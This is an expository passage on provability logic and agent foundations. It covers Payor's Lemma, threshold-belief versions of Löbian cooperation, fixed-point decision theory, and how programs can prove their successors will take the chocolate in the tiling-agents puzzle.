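Kumar then applied the lemma to three agents with different thresholds. Suppose Ann's threshold is 0.7, Bob's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.9. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let □x mean that the probability of x is above 0.9, the strictest threshold. Each agent cooperates if its probability for □E → E exceeds its own threshold. A probability above 0.9 exceeds all three, so □(□E → E) → E follows from the agents' rules, and the lemma gives ⊢ E. The argument works for any number of agents, but it relies on the agents sharing one set of probabilities, while Kumar's setup gives each agent its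 own. Redefining □x to mean that every agent's probability for x is above 0.9 fixes this, because the new □ also obeys the two rules.

Demski raised a more serious objection in a comment. In Christiano's system, a sentence can have probability 1 without being provable. An example is μ, the sentence "my probability for μ is below 1". If P(μ) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the system certain that p(μ) is below 1. That is μ itself, so P(μ) would be 1, a contradiction. So P(μ) is 1, which makes μ false, and a sound theory doesn't prove false sentences. Kumar's derivation of the two rules assumes that probability 1 and provability are the same, so it fails.

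The system is also certain that p(μ) is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99 and every other ordinary fraction less than 1. No ordinary number meets all these conditions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this to prove that any coherent system that obeys the reflection principle gives probability zero to its numbers being the ordinary ones.

Kumar had told another commenter that the result must be legitimate because Christiano's logic is known to be consistent. The objection, however, was that the two rules don't follow in that logic, and nobody disputed its consistency. In October 2024 Kumar added a note to the post, calling its framing "somewhat confused" and advising readers not to take it literally, but still stood by some of the core intuitions.

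Part of the result still holds if "is certain of" replaces "proves" throughout. Suppose the system is certain that its own probabilities obey the usual laws. Since line 1 of the table is a logical truth, the system is then certain of line 2. If it is also certain of the hypothesis in line 3, it is certain of line 4. It is then certain of line 5 by the reflection principle, and therefore of x.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* reports without proof that a system can obey the reflection principle and be certain that its probabilities are coherent. It proves that such a system must give probability zero to a version of the reflection principle stated in the system's own language. In any case, certainty of x is weaker than a proof of x, because the system is also certain of μ, which is false.

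### Cooperating with a known defector

The lemma holds in RKf, but that doesn't make it useful for cooperation. When all three members of one of Critch's groups reason in PA, nobody can exploit them, and the argument for that used Löb's Theorem. Threshold beliefs remove that protection. Let A and B cooperate exactly when □(□E → E), and replace C with a program that always defects.

1. The system proves from C's code that C defects, so it proves that E is false and that p(E) = 0.
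2. It therefore proves ¬□E, which makes □E → E true because its first part is false.
3. By the first rule, it proves □(□E → E).
4. So A and B both cooperate, and C defects.

If A and B are the playground donors, they have lost $200. In PA the second step was impossible, because PA can't prove that E has no proof. This inability was one of the two oddities that Payor suspected cancel each other out. Threshold belief removes it but keeps the other, the weakness of material implication.

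The trouble extends beyond opponents that provably defect. Suppose Ann gives E a probability of 0.3 and knows that this is below her threshold. She is sure that she doesn't believe E, so she is sure of □E → E, and she cooperates. If she gives E a probability of 0.95 instead, □E → E is at least as probable as E, so she cooperates again. An agent that always knows which side of the threshold its belief is on is therefore a CooperateBot. The rule doesn't behave like a version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors", which is how Kumar described it.

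Payor's condition has a different problem. Against DefectBot, □A → B amounts to "I am not confident that I will cooperate", so the program cooperates if it is confident that it isn't confident of cooperating. If the program knows its own beliefs, "I will cooperate" becomes another liar sentence, because the program cooperates exactly when it isn't confident that it will.

A threshold FairBot, which cooperates only if it is more than 90% sure that the others will, is safer. But it no longer guarantees cooperation, because mutual defection is also self-confirming. Nobody seems to have found a rule for uncertain agents that offers both this safety and guaranteed cooperation. The 2026 work by transhumanist_atom_understander on Payor's approach is about ordinary provability. In May 2026, LessWrong's page on the lemma still described a probabilistic version only as a possibility. A probabilistic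 version of the lemma does exist, but its use for cooperation is still only a possibility.

### The rules must still be certain

The members of Kumar's group may act when they are only 70% or 80% sure, but the ⊢ in front of the lemma's hypothesis means the system must still prove that they follow their rules. If Carla has a 5% chance of ignoring hers, the hypothesis isn't a theorem and the lemma doesn't apply. If the hypothesis is a theorem, E is too, and everyone ends up certain of it, whether the thresholds are 0.5 or 0.999.

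A commenter on Kumar's post, dranorter, suggested allowing for unreliable agents by weakening the requirement that each agent cooperate when its condition holds. It then only has to be provable that the agent cooperates with a probability above some level, say 0.95. For three agents, this guarantees a probability above 0.85 that all of them cooperate, because their chances of failure add up to less than 0.15. If x is the statement "the probability of E is above 0.85", the lemma's usual six-line proof gives ⊢ x. But if each agent's probability of cooperating is only slightly above two thirds, the guaranteed probability that all three cooperate is barely above zero.

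Demski replied that the conclusion is also weaker in kind. A proof of E from sound axioms means that the agents do cooperate, while a proof that p(E) is above 0.85 means only that they probably cooperate, if the agent's probabilities are any good. Even in this version, the system must prove how reliable each agent is, so it still needs certainty about the policies.

### A forecast that people act on

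The prediction-market analogy from the commenter on abramdemski's post drops the proofs altogether and keeps only the loop between a belief and its effects.

Suppose a town needs volunteers to finish a flood wall by Saturday, and a prediction market publishes the chance that they will finish on time. If the forecast is 70% or higher, people expect their work to be useful, so many turn up and they have a 95% chance of finishing. If the forecast is lower, only a few turn up and they have a 5% chance.

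| Published forecast | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

Only the forecasts of 5% and 95% are self-confirming. Once the market has settled on either, a trader who makes a small bet against it can't expect a profit. If the price starts at 60%, traders who understand the town will sell until it reaches 5%, and if it starts at 75%, they will buy until it reaches 95%. Whether the town gets its wall therefore depends on the starting price and not on the wall's value.

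Accuracy doesn't favour the good forecast either, because each forecast exactly matches the chance it creates. A rich trader could buy contracts at 5%, push the price past 70% and make money, since the cheap contracts would then pay out 95% of the time. But another trader could profit by pushing the price down from 95%. The table's numbers could also describe a market on a bank run, which is more likely when people expect one, and then the high forecast would be the harmful one.

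Some forecasts can't confirm themselves. If people stay at home when the forecast is high because they think nobody needs them, and turn up when it is low, every forecast may be wrong. This happens if their response changes suddenly at 70%. If the actual chance changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one forecast is right. For example, if the actual chance is 100% minus the forecast, then a forecast of 50% is right.

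### Choosing among beliefs that confirm themselves

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, adds the missing choice. Scott Garrabrant came up with the name and much of the idea, and Demski has developed it further. An agent starts with a view of what would happen under each set of probabilities it might adopt. It rules out every set that would prove wrong once adopted, then picks the one with the best expected results from the rest. In the town, such an agent would publish 95%. It could not publish 100% to encourage people, because the volunteers would still fail 5% of the time. In the bank run, it would choose the low forecast.

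FixDT can work without a separate concept of action. For example, a sprinkler might switch on only if its program is more than 90% sure that it will. Whether the program is sure that the sprinkler will switch on or sure that it will stay off, its belief comes true, so it can water the garden by choosing to believe that it will. The proof-searching sprinkler had no such choice, because Löb's Theorem guaranteed that it would switch on. A program using FixDT compares the two outcomes and can choose "off" when watering would do harm.

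It is hard to learn which beliefs would confirm themselves. If the town has always forecast 5% and the wall has never gone up, the record fits equally well with the theory that people would come if the forecast were high and the theory that they would never come. Forecasting 5% again won't show which theory is right, so a forecaster with the wrong one may never find out.

A good forecast can also be unstable. Demski imagines a news network that reports how many bank runs to expect. A low forecast would be accurate if the network reported exactly that number, but whenever a report is slightly too high, the actual number is even higher. Honest reporters then raise their next forecast, which causes more bank runs. They could deliberately report lower numbers than they expect, but viewers who noticed would add the difference back.

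FixDT also describes only a single agent choosing what to believe. In a group, each member's best belief depends on which beliefs the others adopt, and the theory doesn't specify what happens if several members choose at once. Demski doesn't consider FixDT much of an advance for cooperation. Two agents can cooperate if each believes that the other's choice is correlated with its own, but he knows of no account of how they would learn to believe this.

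## A program that must decide whether to trust its successor

The beliefs that came true in the earlier cases did so because somebody acted on them. The sprinkler program waters the garden once it has a proof that it will water the garden. A program that hands its work to a successor can't make its belief true this way, because believing that the successor will do the work properly doesn't change what the successor does.

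*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, turns this into a small puzzle. A program X receives one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept Y as your successor?

The programmer wants X, its successors, their successors and so on to take the chocolate. X should also accept a wide range of successors. It could play it safe by refusing all successors, or by accepting only exact copies of itself. The second policy has CliqueBot's weakness, since it rejects a successor whose code differs only by an added comment.

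### Good programs

James Payor addressed the puzzle in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*. "Tiling" means that a program approves of programs like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Payor considers finite chains of programs in which each program accepts the next. He calls a program good if every program takes the chocolate in every such chain that starts with it. If X accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z refuses the chocolate, then none of the three is good.

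In other words, a good program takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Payor uses chains because this shorter version defines "good" in terms of itself.

Payor's first program, which he calls Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good, written □good(Y). If PA is sound, every successor that Bot accepts is good, so Bot is good too. Bot accepts the program that refuses all successors and the one that accepts only copies of itself, because PA proves that both are good.

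But Bot rejects its own copy. To accept it, Bot would need a proof of good(Bot), which amounts to:

for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)

"Every Y" includes a program R that refuses chocolate. Suppose PA did prove that Bot is good.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good(Bot) | The supposition |
| 2 | □good(R) → good(R) | Line 1 and Bot's code |
| 3 | good(R) | Line 2, by Löb's Theorem |
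| 4 | ¬good(R) | R's code |

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove that Bot is good, and Bot rejects a successor that would have worked well.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, they found that an agent cannot prove that another agent's conclusions will be true unless the other agent reasons in a strictly weaker system.

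For example, suppose a program called Bot 1 has the axioms of PA plus an axiom that any program PA proves to be good is good. Bot 1 can then prove that Bot is good, so it accepts Bot. But it can't prove that every program its own axioms prove to be good is good, so it rejects its own copy. Bot 2, with a further axiom, accepts Bot 1, and so on. Starting from Bot 10, ten handovers lead down to Bot, and each successor can prove less than the one before. Stronger axioms only move the problem to the stronger program because, as *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) notes for a series of theories, none can prove that everything it proves is true.

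### Why a policy cannot supply the missing step

Two FairBots also need a sentence of the form □x → x, and it follows from their code, which makes them cooperate once they find a proof. Bot's code doesn't connect a proof of good(Y) to Y's behaviour, because Bot accepts Y without changing Y's code. The sentence □good(R) → good(R) is true only because PA has no proof that R is good, which is a fact about PA that Bot can't bring about. If Bot could rewrite every successor it accepted to make it good, the sentence would follow from Bot's code, but Bot would then be writing its successors instead of judging them.

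cousin_it tried to copy FairBot's method anyway. In this version, X takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X accepts its own copy, since "if X is good, then X is good" is trivial, and it accepts every provably good program. Unfortunately it accepts all other programs too. Let a stand for "X accepts Y", where Y can be any program.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
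|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → (good(X) → good(Y)) | A good program accepts only good successors |
| 2 | □a → □(good(X) → good(Y)) | Line 1, by necessitation and distributivity |
| 3 | □(good(X) → good(Y)) → a | X's code |
| 4 | □a → a | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | a | Line 4, by Löb's Theorem |

X has made a belief come true, but the belief is only that X will accept Y. If Y is R, then accepting Y stops X from being good, so the statement "if X is good, then Y is good" is true because X is not good.

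cousin_it's working version counts handovers. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now accepts Y exactly when PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, neither can Y. X still accepts its own copy, but the argument in the table fails at line 1. If X accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1.

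This X is good if PA is sound. It takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Its successors therefore can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and so on for any number of steps. Wei Dai suggested a different rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that Y accepts only programs that X accepts. cousin_it found a program that the original rule accepts but Dai's doesn't.

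### Payor's repair

Payor changes what a program has to prove about its successors. Call a program careful if it takes the chocolate and each successor it accepts is provably careful:

careful(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and □careful(Y) for every Y that X accepts

Payor treats this as a new version of "good", but a separate word makes the two properties easier to tell apart. The definition refers to itself only inside □, so we can construct it with Gödel's device, as we did Löb's sentence L.

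CarefulBot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □careful(Y). To show that CarefulBot is careful, PA has to prove:

for every Y, □careful(Y) → □careful(Y)

This is trivial, so PA proves that CarefulBot is careful, and CarefulBot accepts its own copy. Bot had to infer a fact about Y from a proof about Y, but CarefulBot needs only the proof, which it has whenever it accepts a program.

Payor's explanation is that PA can show, for any particular length, that if x has a proof no longer than that, x is true. It can check every proof up to that length, and if one of them proves x, PA has proved x. But Bot needs a single proof that covers proofs of all lengths. CarefulBot shows in advance only that a proof will be available each time a successor comes up. Payor marks his general claim about lengths as needing a citation. He says a user called Giles proposed the idea behind the repair 13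 years earlier.

The fact that CarefulBot accepts itself doesn't establish that its successors will take the chocolate. Suppose it accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. There is a proof that Y takes the chocolate, but for Z there may be only a proof that such a proof exists. Someone who believes that PA is sound can infer that whatever it proves is true, and conclude that every careful program is good. That inference can't be made within PA. If PA were inconsistent, CarefulBot would accept R and still count as careful.

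For the same reason, PA can't prove that CarefulBot is good, so Bot rejects CarefulBot. CarefulBot does accept Bot. Payor sketches a proof, using Löb's Theorem, that every provably good program is provably careful, and therefore that CarefulBot accepts every program that Bot accepts. The sketch assumes that whenever X accepts Y, PA can prove that it does. That holds for a program that accepts after finding a proof, but it can fail for one that accepts because some proof doesn't exist.

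### Whether "careful" names one property

A commenter objected that equations like the definition of "careful" usually have infinitely many solutions. If so, two programmers could construct different properties that fit the definition, and their programs might reject each other. CarefulBot would then be little better than a program that accepts only its own copies.

The commenter later withdrew the objection, because Löb's Theorem rules out the problem it raised. Let c and d be two properties that fit the definition, and let S be the sentence "c and d apply to exactly the same programs". Suppose S has a proof. Then a program is provably c exactly when it is provably d. The definition of each property depends only on whether a program takes the chocolate and on what is provable about its successors, so c and d apply to the same programs, and S holds. This shows □S → S, so PA proves S by Löb's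 Theorem. Two independently written CarefulBots can therefore accept each other because of the same theorem that stops Bot from trusting its copy.

### What the repair leaves out

CarefulBot still rejects some successors that it ought to accept. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y exactly when □□careful(Y), meaning that there is a proof that a proof of careful(Y) exists. If PA is sound, □□careful(Y) and □careful(Y) hold for the same programs Y, so this program accepts the same successors as CarefulBot.

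To accept it, CarefulBot would need PA to prove □□careful(Y) → □careful(Y) for every Y. For R, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's Theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent, which no sound system proves about itself. The FairBot that searched for □□B had a similar problem with PrudentBot, although it made the same moves as the original FairBot.

The repair works because the successor happens to search for proofs the same way CarefulBot does, which leaves a place to insert an extra □. It doesn't give CarefulBot general trust in its own proofs, and Payor calls it brittle. One could let the program nest any number of boxes, but he expects that to cause other difficulties. He would prefer a theory in which the repair didn't have to be designed by hand.

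Another commenter suggested accepting a small risk at each handover, provided the risks shrink fast enough. If the first handover has a 1% chance of going wrong and the risk halves each time after that, the chance that the whole line keeps taking the chocolate stays above 98%. With a constant risk of 1%, that chance falls to about 37% after 100 handovers.

Payor agreed that realistic cases may call for probabilities, but asked why anyone should trust those probabilities. The best approach he knew was logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved sentences and treats them as market prices, so that no trader with limited computing time and bounded risk can make unlimited profits. In the long run, such a system defers to its later self, so if it is told that it will later give an event some probability, it gives the event about that probability now. But the guarantee allows any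 finite number of mistakes along the way, and trusting a single bad successor could be one of them.

### Demski's hope for Payor's Lemma

Demski is no longer interested in solving the successor problem with logic. Löb's Theorem fails for probabilistic beliefs, and he thinks results based on such beliefs can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He would also rather have agents maximise expected value than try to prove that each action is safe.

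A reader asked Demski whether the obstacle matters for an AI system that keeps one level of its learning method fixed while everything below it improves. Demski was less optimistic about that approach. He argued that if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains smaller agents with their own opinions about self-improvement.

Demski and colleagues studied agents that choose by expected value and can change what they will do in other situations. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's reward depends on what it does, not on whether self-modification led to it. Another is that the agent's separate decisions are already coordinated.

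Demski and colleagues illustrate poor coordination with an agent that twice chooses between a red button and a green one. The experimenter erases the agent's memory of the first choice but tells it which round it is in. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red in the other round, it does best by pressing red in this one. It would gain by modifying itself to press green in both, so the theorems have to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues call one version of the coordination assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent's trust in itself follows almost directly from that assumption. A later version makes the agent reason about its own decision procedure, but still assumes that its best single choice fits the best pair of choices.

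Demski expects the important results about successors to involve coordination, and is optimistic that Payor's Lemma can replace Löb's Theorem there. The two buttons are an example of how it could help. Let x be "the agent presses green both times", and suppose that in each round the agent presses green if □(□x → x), where □ means provability. The two rounds are then like two members of one of Critch's groups. By Payor's Lemma, x is true, so the agent gets $10.

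But the programmer chose green when writing the rule. The same rule with red in place of green would earn $5, and the lemma gives no reason to prefer either colour. If □ instead means confidence above a threshold, the rule fails as it did against a known defector. An agent that was sure of having pressed red in the first round would still be sure of □x → x, press green in the second round and get nothing.

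So far, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* has used Payor's Lemma to prove its theorem about groups, and a version of the lemma holds for threshold beliefs. Demski and colleagues' proofs about self-modification don't use the lemma, and nobody seems to have published a result that uses it to show that an agent can trust a successor.
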